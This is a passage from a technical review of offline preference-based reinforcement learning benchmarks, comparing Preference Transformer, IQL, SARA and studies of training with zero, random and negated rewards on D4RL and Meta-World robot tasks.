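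Labeling each step with the product of its weight and reward would not be a simple fix, because a step's weight depends on the segment. A step in the middle of a recording belongs to 100 different segments of 100 steps and may have a different weight in each. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights in policy learning to future work.

The reward depends on history, but the policy and value networks of IQL, which Kim and colleagues used throughout, receive only the current state. Two identical states with different pasts can carry different rewards, so the value network can only learn something like their average. When Kim and colleagues added historical information to the input of both networks, Preference Transformer's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion. They suspect the cause is IQL's settings, which its designers tuned for policies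 without memory.

### Scores with human and scripted labels

The main experiment compared three reward models trained on the same human labels. The simplest was a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, whose output depends only on the current state and action. The second was an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and it weighted all steps equally. The third was Preference Transformer. IQL then learned a policy from each relabelled dataset, and Kim and colleagues averaged the results over eight runs.

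The Preference Transformer researchers collected the labels themselves. They labelled 100 queries for each medium AntMaze dataset and 1,000 for each large one. For hopper and walker2d, they labelled 500 for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert one. They also labelled 100 or 500 for each dataset on Robosuite, a simulator in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a drinks can. The Robosuite data was recorded by either one skilled person or six people of mixed ability operating the arm remotely, and the score is the percentage of successful attempts. Labelling reportedly took at most ten minutes for every dataset except locomotion-medium-expert and the large mazes. For 500 queries, that would leave 1.2 seconds to compare two three-second clips, so the figure can hardly be right for all of them.

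| Tasks (four datasets each) | Who labelled | Feed-forward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and walker2d | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| AntMaze | Scripted teacher | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and walker2d | Scripted teacher | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
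| Robosuite | Scripted teacher | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer came first in all three groups and almost matched the true reward on locomotion, but its gains over the feed-forward network were very uneven. On the mazes it scored higher on all four datasets, by 14 to 46 points. On locomotion its lead totaled 85 points across four datasets, but 73 of those came from hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 84.5 and the feed-forward network scored 11.6. The two were level on both walker2d datasets. On Robosuite the transformer's lead was smaller than the spread between runs, and the feed-forward network scored higher on the cube-lifting data from mixed operators, 91.0 to 86.8.

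The comparison also does not show how much the importance weights contributed, because the LSTM uses equal weights and is a different type of network from the transformer.

A scripted teacher weighs all steps equally, so its labels partly test whether the transformer wins because it captures how people judge. If that is the reason, its lead should disappear with these labels. The lead did disappear on locomotion, where the LSTM came out ahead, but on AntMaze the transformer still scored 50.0 against 26.3 for the feed-forward network. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history produces a better-shaped reward even when the labels do not depend on history. If so, the advantage on AntMaze is little evidence about human judgement. Individual results also vary widely. On hopper-medium-expert, Preference Transformer scored 69.0 with human labels and 39.1 with scripted ones, with standard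 deviations of about 34 and 29.

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted labels in every group. Kim and colleagues' own answers also often disagreed with the program's. On walker2d, their instructions were to rate a robot lower if it was about to fall or walked on one leg, even if it covered more ground. A program that adds up the true reward over 100 steps can favour a robot that lunges forward and falls. Based on both findings, they conclude that benchmarks built on scripted labels may be misleading and call for new ones.

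Kim and colleagues' own experiments have a related difficulty, because the labels follow the written instructions but the normalised score uses the true reward. They defend this on the ground that the labellers know the tasks well. For the four AntMaze tasks, they also judged the policies by eye, using 40 sets of queries per comparison. Each query showed two trajectories from policies trained on different rewards, without revealing which was which. The evaluators skipped queries in which both robots failed equally, and they preferred the policies from Preference Transformer to those from either of the other models. The evaluators were again the researchers, so the test shows that the policies match the preferences of the people who supplied the labels, which is the aim of the method, but it is weaker evidence of what other people would prefer.

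The double backflip is the clearest case for a reward model with memory, because the reward has to account for how many rotations the hopper has completed. Kim and colleagues trained this behaviour online. The hopper first explored for 10,000 steps without a task, and then they alternated between making 100 new queries and further training. After three rounds, or 300 queries, the hopper performed double backflips with Preference Transformer but failed to learn them with the Markovian reward. According to their project page, both reward models trained on the same 300 queries, and the agent with the Markovian reward struggled to land. The task has only videos and no score, but a benchmark reward for ordinary hopping could not have produced the behaviour by accident.

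### Simpler networks, better tuned

In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) retrained a feed-forward reward model on Kim and colleagues' human labels, with two changes. They tuned how long the reward model trained, and they trained it on random 64-step pieces of the 100-step segments, giving each piece the label of its whole segment. Sampling pieces produces more varied training examples from the same labels, but they consider it unsuitable for models that depend on history.

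Retuning raised the feed-forward network's score from 11.6 to 70.2 on hopper-medium-replay and from 57.8 to 103.0 on hopper-medium-expert. Averaged over the four locomotion datasets, the retuned network scores 87.8, compared with 83.7 for Preference Transformer and 84.4 for training on the true reward. On the four Robosuite datasets, the averages are 79.7, 74.7 and 78.6. The simpler model therefore closes the whole gap on average, though its scores on hopper-medium-replay still varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 against 4 for the transformer. Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from the original paper without retuning it, used five seeds, and did not test the mazes, where the original gap was widest. Still, they found that a feed-forward reward model is easy to train for too short or too long a time, and a badly chosen stopping point seems enough to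 explain most of the locomotion gap.

Their main proposal removes the reward network altogether. By the Bellman equation, a reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows,

r = Q(s, a) − γV(next state).

Inverse preference learning trains Q directly on the preference labels. It computes the reward that Q implies, which is Q minus the discounted value of the next state, and inserts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. If Q is 50, the next state's value is 49 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 50 − 48.51 = 1.49. The method needs a penalty on the squared implied reward, because the labels leave a constant in the reward undetermined and Q can otherwise grow without limit. Removing the penalty lowered the score on hopper-medium-replay from 73.6 to 10.4. With the penalty, the method averaged 79.1 on locomotion and 79.3 on Robosuite, using less than a tenth of Preference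 Transformer's parameters.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the mazes in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare segments, discarded the work of those who fell below an accuracy threshold on expert-labelled examples, and trained both kinds of reward model on the remaining labels. They combined each model with IQL, CQL and TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value while a behaviour cloning term keeps the policy near the recorded actions. The table shows averages over three seeds. Adroit is a set of simulated robot hand tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail.

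| Offline learner | Locomotion, feed-forward | Locomotion, transformer | AntMaze, feed-forward | AntMaze, transformer | Adroit, feed-forward | Adroit, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| CQL | 50.1 | 55.7 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| TD3+BC | 51.9 | 71.8 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, particularly on tasks with sparse rewards. This fits their results with CQL and TD3+BC reasonably well, but with IQL, the learner Kim and colleagues used in the original experiment, the two reward models differ by 0.2 points on the mazes. On the four medium and large mazes from that experiment, the feed-forward network averages 51.7 and the transformer 51.1, whereas Kim and colleagues reported 20.2 for the feed-forward network and 49.4 for the transformer. The labels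 were different, so this is not a strict replication, but it shows that a Markovian reward can be good enough for these mazes.

On hopper-medium-replay, the result even reversed: with IQL and crowd labels, the feed-forward network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7, whereas Kim and colleagues reported 11.6 and 84.5. That dataset alone puts the transformer behind on average across the locomotion datasets with IQL; on the other eight, it leads by about three points. On Adroit, most of the transformer's lead with IQL comes from a single hammering dataset. With three seeds and swings of 60 points on one dataset, averages like these cannot show which architecture is better.

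One possible cause of the transformer's failures is the length of its input. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, with the same crowd labels, transformer rewards gave lower and less stable scores than feed-forward rewards on the medium-replay locomotion data. The paper plots both rewards over a 712-step hopper episode that ends in a fall. The feed-forward reward followed the jumping, landing and falling, while the transformer's reward hardly responded to them and repeated a 200-step cycle for the first 600 steps. The labelled segments were 200 steps long, and the transformer learned no position embeddings beyond that length, so it has to process a longer episode in pieces. Cutting the episode into separate 200-step blocks would explain the cycle, since the position embeddings start again at each cut. A window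 that slides forward one step at a time, as Kim and colleagues describe, should not create such a cycle, because each new step takes the same final position once the window is full. The plot may therefore reflect a particular way of relabelling more than the architecture.

The same paper uses a different remedy for weak rewards, an ensemble of three feed-forward networks. In a poor halfcheetah run, the raw reward hardly varied from state to state, as Gao and colleagues also found on the robot arm. Rescaling the average of the three networks to a standard range magnifies both the differences and the errors. Rescaling each network's output before averaging lets some of the errors cancel. This step raised the average score on the nine locomotion datasets from 80.3 to 82.9, but it hurt performance when applied to the true reward.

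Other methods from the same period also learn from comparisons but use them differently. Hindsight preference learning uses the unlabelled recordings to learn what outcomes tend to follow a step. PRIOR uses a learned model of the environment to estimate how important each state is. Contrastive preference learning assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones, and trains the policy without a reward model. RIME adds a classifier to detect wrong labels.

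### SARA and mistaken labels

Wrong labels are a particular problem for the Bradley–Terry loss, which reacts most strongly to labels that contradict the model. If the model correctly scores one segment 3 points above the other, a wrong label pushes on the sums about 20 times as hard as a correct one. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites estimates that between 5 and 38 per cent of labels are wrong in practice, and a disagreement rate of about 25 per cent between people labelling the same material.

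Their method, SARA, gives up the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs themselves. It works as follows.

1. Put every preferred segment into one set and every rejected segment into another. Both segments of a tie go into both sets.
2. Pass each segment through a transformer and average over its steps, so that each segment becomes one vector.
3. Split each set at random into two halves, and let a second transformer condense each half into a single vector. This gives two "preferred" vectors and two "rejected" ones.
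4. Adjust both transformers so that vectors from the same set point in similar directions and vectors from different sets point in different directions. Draw new halves in every pass over the data.
5. After training, condense the whole preferred set into one fixed vector, z*.
6. Reward each recorded step with the cosine similarity between z* and the vector for the trajectory up to that step.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. The reward therefore measures how much the behaviour so far resembles the behaviour people chose. Like Preference Transformer's reward, it depends on history.

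SARA is robust to wrong labels because it learns from sets of segments. If 20 per cent of 100 labels are wrong, the preferred set contains 80 segments that belong there and 20 that don't. The loss rewards features that both random halves share, and the majority determines most of these. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the vectors for the hopper's labelled segments and found that several segments with a "preferred" label but a low true reward lay far from z*. However, SARA discards degrees of preference, so a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts the same in the preferred set as an excellent segment that beat a good one.

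They tested SARA on the same four locomotion datasets and human labels as Kim and colleagues, and on two Kitchen datasets with labels from another group. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels that were not ties, trained policies with IQL, and re-ran Preference Transformer, using eight seeds for each method. They also ran Preference Transformer with a filter that skips up to 30 per cent of the comparisons, choosing those that fit the model worst on the theory that they are the most likely to be mistakes. The table gives the average over the four locomotion datasets, computed from their results for each. Training with the true reward gives an average of 89.5.

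| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with filter | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| 10 per cent | 87.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| 20 per cent | 74.8 | 81.5 | 88.2 |
| 40 per cent | 66.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |

With unaltered human labels, SARA and Preference Transformer are level, each ahead on three of the six datasets, including Kitchen. At 20 per cent, SARA has lost nothing and Preference Transformer has lost 12 points, mostly on the hopper. Preference Transformer still scored 109.4 on walker2d-medium-expert. At 40 per cent, SARA fell behind on the Kitchen dataset without full solutions, 42.7 to 49.5.

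Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with Preference Transformer on all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. SARA won 16, by 5.5 points on average, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes of the paired differences, gave a p-value of 0.0065. The test assumes 24 independent cases, but these are six datasets, each used at four error rates, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

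An ablation by Rajaram and colleagues supports their account of the mechanism. They applied the same kind of training to individual segments instead of sets, then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the resulting vectors. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, this version scored 64.2 on hopper-medium-replay and 57.2 on walker2d-medium-replay, compared with 82.9 and 76.3 for SARA. The two versions scored about the same on the medium-expert datasets. The comparison omits the AntMaze tasks, where Preference Transformer first showed its largest lead, because An and colleagues, who developed a competing method, had noted a critical bug there.

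Rajaram and colleagues also correlated each learned reward with the true reward, step by step over the full datasets. With unaltered human labels, SARA reached 0.39 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.55 on hopper-medium-expert, 0.73 on walker2d-medium-replay and 0.84 on walker2d-medium-expert. Preference Transformer reached 0.04, −0.09, 0.34 and 0.50 on the same datasets. A low correlation does not prove that a reward is bad, since the people who labelled the clips cared about things the true reward leaves out, and a reward can be useful even if its timing differs. On hopper-medium-expert, Preference Transformer's reward led to a score of 89.6, compared with 80.8 for the true reward. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from good comparisons can serve policy learning better than the benchmark's own when the recordings contain many expert trajectories. But the spread between runs, 28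 points for one reward and 45 for the other, is too large to show that either is better, and IQL may hardly need a reward on this dataset.

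## What offline learners score with zero, random and negated rewards

To test whether IQL needs a reward on a dataset such as hopper-medium-expert, one can replace the recorded rewards with useless ones, retrain, and score the new policy under the true reward. If the score stays about the same, a preference method that reaches that score on the dataset gives little evidence that its reward model learned anything. Two studies ran this test across many datasets. Shin and colleagues used constant rewards to find benchmarks suitable for evaluating their own method. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) also used random and negated rewards.

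### Constant rewards on 17 tasks

Shin and colleagues trained AWR on 17 D4RL tasks in three ways: with the true reward, with a reward of zero at every step, and with every reward replaced by the dataset's average. They averaged each result over three seeds and also measured the return of a random policy. To compare tasks, they computed a degradation percentage,

degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W).

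T is the return after training on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst of the returns from the three alternatives, which are training on the average reward, training on zero reward, and a random policy. A result of 100 means that the three alternatives had equal returns and the true reward did better. A result of 0 means that at least one alternative did as well as the true reward or better.

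On Maze2D-umaze, the true reward scores 104.4 (T), the average reward is the best alternative at 56.5 (B), and the random policy is the worst at 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87 per cent. On hopper-medium, the average reward scores 1,192.8 and the true reward 1,152.1, so T − B is negative and the degradation is counted as 0.

The table shows the 14 tasks other than Kitchen. The last column gives the true-reward return on the D4RL scale, using the reference returns given earlier for the hopper and the halfcheetah.

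| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation, % | D4RL score with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 | – |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3 | – |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7 | – |
| flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3 | – |
| halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
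| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6 | 35.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5 | 35.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
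| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2 | 19.8 |
| hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0 | 18.2 |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20 per cent, which left five tasks, on which they compared rules for choosing pairs. They concluded that datasets of expert behaviour need no reward, because a learner that stays close to the recordings imitates the expert anyway. They also concluded that the reward matters when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks.

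On all five hopper datasets, training with the average reward scored higher than training with zero reward. The average reward adds up to more over an episode the longer the hopper stays up, while zero reward does not. On halfcheetah, whose episodes all have the same length, the differences were mostly small, and neither reward was consistently better. Shin and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds for these results, so a gap like the 82 points on hopper-medium-replay may be noise.

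### When the true reward fails too

The last column of the table makes some of the zeros less meaningful. With the true reward, AWR scored 6.0 on halfcheetah-expert and 18.2 on hopper-expert, where behaviour cloning scores 92.9 and 110.6 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The zeros there mean that AWR failed with the true reward and did about as badly without it.

The conclusion still holds for expert data when tested with a learner that worked. Shin and colleagues repeated the test with CQL and with BCQ and BEAR, two value-based methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. On halfcheetah-expert, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward, compared with 12,135 for the reference expert. On hopper-expert, BEAR scored higher with either constant reward (2,926 and 2,826) than with the true reward (2,111).

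BEAR also has the clearest example of a degradation score of zero that is uninformative. On Maze2D-medium, it returned 18.6 with the true reward, while a random policy returned 44.8. The formula therefore gives no degradation, but the other three learners all lost more than half of their true-reward return on the same maze.

The percentage can also mislead in the other direction. Halfcheetah-random has a degradation of 20.0% (19.98% from the printed returns, so just short of the threshold), but AWR scored 2.3 with the true reward and 1.9 with zero reward, and neither policy ran. CQL's results are a better reason to keep the dataset, since it scored 27.6 with the true reward and about 1 with zero reward.

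On medium-quality data, the effect of replacing the true reward depends on the learner. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR degraded by less than 5 per cent, whereas CQL scored 47.4 with the true reward, 11.5 with the average reward and −1.9 with zero reward. AWR lost little because it had gained little from the true reward. It scored 35.6 with that reward, while behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, scored 35.9.

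The choice of denominator also affects the results. In the 2021 version of the study, Shin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the true-reward return alone and set the threshold at 25 per cent. With that denominator, the same AWR runs gave 45.9 per cent on Maze2D-umaze and 539.1 per cent on halfcheetah-random, where the true-reward return of 11 is close to zero and inflates the ratio.

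The Kitchen rows are inconsistent. All returns there are between 0.2 and 0.5 of a subtask, printed to one decimal. For Kitchen-complete, the true reward and zero reward both return 0.3, so the degradation should be 0, but the printed figure is 25.0. Rounding could explain this, because unrounded returns of 0.34 and 0.255 would give 25 per cent. It cannot explain Kitchen-mixed, where the average reward returned 0.5 against 0.3 for the true reward, but the printed degradation is 16.7 instead of 0. Kitchen-complete was included among the five benchmarks because of that 25 per cent. Its degradation with the other three learners was 0, 12 and 14 per cent, so the evidence for including it is weak.

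### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer. Their data came from the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, with five D4RL datasets for each, and from 15 Meta-World tasks. They used three wrong rewards:

- zero at every step;
- a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each step;
- the true reward with its sign reversed, so that the hopper loses reward for staying up and moving forward.

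Li and colleagues also credit Shin and colleagues with a finding about random rewards, but this seems to be a misreading. The "random" entry in Shin and colleagues' study is 18.3 for every hopper dataset, so it must be the return of a random policy.

For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the parameters that control pessimism, using two seeds on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They kept the setting with the best true score and trained ten new agents with it, testing each over 50 episodes. They did not tune Decision Transformer, which has no such parameter. Including smaller tests, they trained about 16,000 agents. All except the Decision Transformers took an estimated 82,962 machine hours, or nine and a half years on one machine.

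This tuning favours the wrong rewards, because someone who has only a wrong reward has no true score to choose settings by. The results therefore show that a good setting exists, but a user may not find it. The two studies' CQL runs on halfcheetah-medium-replay suggest how much the tuning matters. Their scores with the true reward are close, at 47.4 and 48.2. With zero reward, Shin and colleagues' CQL scored −1.9 using settings recommended by one of the algorithm's designers, while Li and colleagues' scored 34.2 after tuning, which chose a pessimism coefficient of 0.1 for the true reward and 100 for each of the wrong ones.

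Two tuning seeds were also too few in some cases. PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 on hopper-medium-expert during tuning but 58.8 over the ten final runs.

### Removing the falls

On the hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues changed the data as well as the reward. Before training on a wrong reward, they deleted the last step of every episode that ended in a fall. If these steps stay, falling is part of the recorded behaviour, so a learner that only stays within the data support need not avoid it. Removing only the end-of-episode flag would have left meaningless data, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of a real next state for these steps.

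A drop in score could therefore come from the wrong reward or from the missing falls. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues also trained on the true reward with the falls deleted. The table gives the average of their results on the ten hopper and walker2d datasets. Behaviour cloning averages 54.8.

| Learner | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
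| ATAC | 80.2 | 80.7 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| PSPI | 82.1 | 81.6 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 71.2 | – | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| IQL | 71.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| CQL | 73.5 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 40.1 |

ATAC and PSPI score no lower without the falls, so their remaining columns do measure the effect of the reward. Replacing the reward with zeros lowers ATAC's average score by about five points and PSPI's by about fifteen, and both stay well above behaviour cloning even when the reward is negated. Decision Transformer scores almost the same whatever the reward. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

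Deleting the falls lowers IQL's and CQL's scores more than any wrong reward does. With the same data, IQL averaged 33.3 with the true reward and at least 44.7 with each of the wrong ones. CQL averaged 21.1 with the true reward, about the same as with zero and random rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that unstable value estimates are the cause. The target for an episode's final step is known because it is just the reward, while the target for every other step includes another estimate. Without final steps, nothing corrects errors in the estimates.

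Li and colleagues write that CQL with wrong rewards fails almost completely on all walker2d datasets. With zero reward, its score fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on medium, from 74.1 to 0.5 on medium-replay and from 109.3 to 0.8 on medium-expert. But CQL did about as badly with the true reward and no falls, scoring 2.1, 0.4 and −0.2, so the missing falls are enough to explain the collapse. The collapse also does not occur on walker2d-expert, where CQL scores about 108 whatever the reward.

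The experiment has no runs that combine a wrong reward with the original data, with nothing deleted. This combination matters most for preference learning, where researchers normally replace the rewards and keep the episode endings. Shin and colleagues appear to have kept the endings, but they did not test IQL.

Deleting the falls also gives the learner some help. Whoever deletes them has to know that falls should be avoided, and a pessimistic learner then assigns falling a low value because the data doesn't cover it. ATAC's score with a zero reward comes from the recordings plus this one piece of knowledge about the task.

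### IQL on each dataset

Most of the preference studies described so far train their policies with IQL, so its individual scores are worth examining. Li and colleagues' standard errors are mostly below 4 points but reach 13 on hopper-expert.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
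| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 109.2 | 77.9 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 |
| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| walker2d-random | 1.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
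| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 110.9 | 111.0 | 108.4 | 103.0 | 108.3 |
| halfcheetah-random | 1.9 | 18.6 | – | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 50.0 | – | 39.3 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 43.7 | – | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 96.8 | – | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

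On hopper-medium, walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert, IQL scores roughly the same with any of the three wrong rewards as with the true reward, and on hopper-medium the negated reward gives the highest score of all. On walker2d-medium-expert, using zero rewards lowers the score by less than five points. A learned reward that only matches the true reward's score on these four datasets therefore does little or no better than a zero reward.

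On hopper-medium-expert, however, IQL scores 56 points higher with the true reward than with a zero reward. The negated reward recovers most of that gap, scoring 94.5 against 109.2 for the true reward. The reward itself can't explain this, since it penalises exactly what the score measures. Wrong rewards, such as zero and negated ones, can therefore give quite different scores.

### Where wrong rewards fail

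The clearest failures are on the medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d. This data comes from every stage of a policy's training, so a learner can stay close to it while behaving well or badly. ATAC's score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 65.7 with zero, 77.2 with random and 48.1 with negated rewards. PSPI's fell from 101.4 to 32.4, 46.9 and 31.0. Deleting the falls doesn't explain any of the drop for these two learners, because they still scored about 99 with the true reward and the falls deleted.

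Li and colleagues also recorded how long the robots stayed up. With the negated reward, PSPI's hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test. Its score of 31.0 is a return of about 989, or 0.99 per step. The survival bonus is 1 per step, so speed contributed nothing and the hopper was balancing on the spot. With the true reward it also lasted 1,000 steps, but its return was about 3,280.

Standing still for a whole episode scores about 31 points on the hopper's D4RL scale because of the survival bonus. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 when trained with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one. The policy trained with the negated reward stayed up for 959 steps on average, compared with 79 for the other, and nearly all of its return is the survival bonus. Its score is much higher, but the robot still hasn't learned to hop forward.

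On hopper-medium, policies trained on the wrong rewards do move. ATAC scored 94.0 with zero rewards and 84.8 with the true reward. Its hopper stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps with zero rewards, compared with 808 with the true reward. The recorded runs in the dataset average 457 steps and a score of 44.3. Behaviour cloning scores 53.3, so imitation alone does not explain the result.

Li and colleagues had no falls to delete on halfcheetah, so deletions don't affect the comparison. Except on the expert dataset, learners trained with wrong rewards at best match behaviour cloning in most cases. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 46.4 with zero reward, and IQL fell from 94.8 to 56.5. CQL was an exception, scoring 81.2 with zero reward and 75.2 with the true reward.

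Even on the halfcheetah datasets where the reward matters, it may improve scores only slightly. On halfcheetah-medium, IQL scores 50.0 with the true reward and cloning scores 42.2, so a preference method can gain less than eight points over cloning unless its learned reward works better than the true one. Halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-medium-expert are more useful tests, because the true reward raises IQL's score from about 2 to 18.6 on the first and gives a score 27 points above cloning's on the second.

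### Meta-World with episodes that end on success

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories, 10 from a scripted controller that solves the task and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They tested the policies on 50 goals absent from the recordings. They shifted the true reward to lie between −1 and 0 and ended each episode when the robot reached its goal, flagging the final step. A failed attempt ran for 500 steps.

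The flag matters because, according to Li and colleagues, the recordings would not in general favour the right behaviour in the original environment, where successes and failures all last 500 steps. The results below therefore do not carry over to Meta-World data without the flag. They are success rates in per cent, averaged from the individual results for the 15 tasks. Behaviour cloning averages 71.

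| Learner | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| PSPI | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| IQL | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| Decision Transformer | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| CQL | 48 | 43 | 42 |

With the negated reward, every step earns between 0 and 1, so a robot that takes 500 steps collects more than one that finishes quickly. ATAC and PSPI still reach the goal about as often as with the original reward, but IQL's success rate dropped from 60 to 11 per cent at inserting a peg and from 58 to 23 per cent at closing a box.

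These datasets are a limited test of reward learning because the true reward improves performance so little. None of the five learners beats cloning by more than two or three points on average, and IQL does no better with the true reward than with zero. The true reward makes a larger difference on some individual tasks. ATAC inserted an object by hand in 80 per cent of attempts with the true reward and 36 per cent with zero, but on the box task it succeeded in 20 per cent with the true reward and 50 per cent with zero.

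### Comparing the two studies

In both studies, the reward is nearly redundant on expert data, at least for learners that work on such data. Scores on hopper-medium also hold up under constant rewards in both. This is one of the better-supported individual results, because the studies used different learners and probably handled falls differently. On random halfcheetah data, learners in both studies need the true reward, once they are good enough to benefit from it.

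The two studies disagree about hopper-medium-replay. Shin and colleagues found no degradation there with AWR. Applying the same formula to Li and colleagues' scores for true and zero rewards, with a random policy as the worst case, gives a degradation of 35 per cent for ATAC and 73 per cent for IQL. The missing falls explain part of IQL's figure but none of ATAC's. The studies more likely disagree because AWR scored only 32.7 with the true reward, about what a hopper gets by standing still, so it had little to lose. BEAR, which scored about 39 with the true reward, also lost nothing. CQL had the highest true-reward return of Shin and colleagues' four learners on this dataset, and it lost about a fifth of that return with the average reward and over three-quarters with zero.

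Li and colleagues propose a summary measure of their own, the estimated positive data bias. It is

J* / max(J* − worst, 0),

where J* is an estimate of the best achievable return and "worst" is the lowest of the returns from zero, random and negated rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC gives 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, on hopper-medium and 1.9 on hopper-medium-replay. On hopper-expert all three wrong rewards score above 100 and the measure is infinite. A high value means that the recordings nearly determine the outcome by themselves.

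Shin and colleagues compare the true reward with the best of the trivial alternatives, so one constant reward that happens to score well is enough to disqualify a dataset. Li and colleagues take the worst of three wrong rewards, so a single bad run can make a dataset seem to need a good reward. Their measure also leaves out the learner's score with the true reward, so it doesn't distinguish a dataset that needs a good reward from a learner that fails on that dataset with any reward. To judge a preference method, it is simpler and more useful to run the same learner on the same data with the true reward, the learned reward and a zero reward, and to report each score separately. The OPRIDE experiment on the pushing task included such a zero-reward run, and Choi and colleagues ran wrong-reward checks for LiRE on their own Meta-World recordings.

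Neither of the two large studies tested AntMaze. Behaviour cloning scores zero on its medium and large mazes, so a learner that imitates the data when its reward is uninformative should also fail there. This is an inference, and it may not hold for pessimistic learners such as ATAC, which can do much better than cloning on other data without a useful reward.

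## How a constant reward becomes imitation, and how episode endings reveal the task

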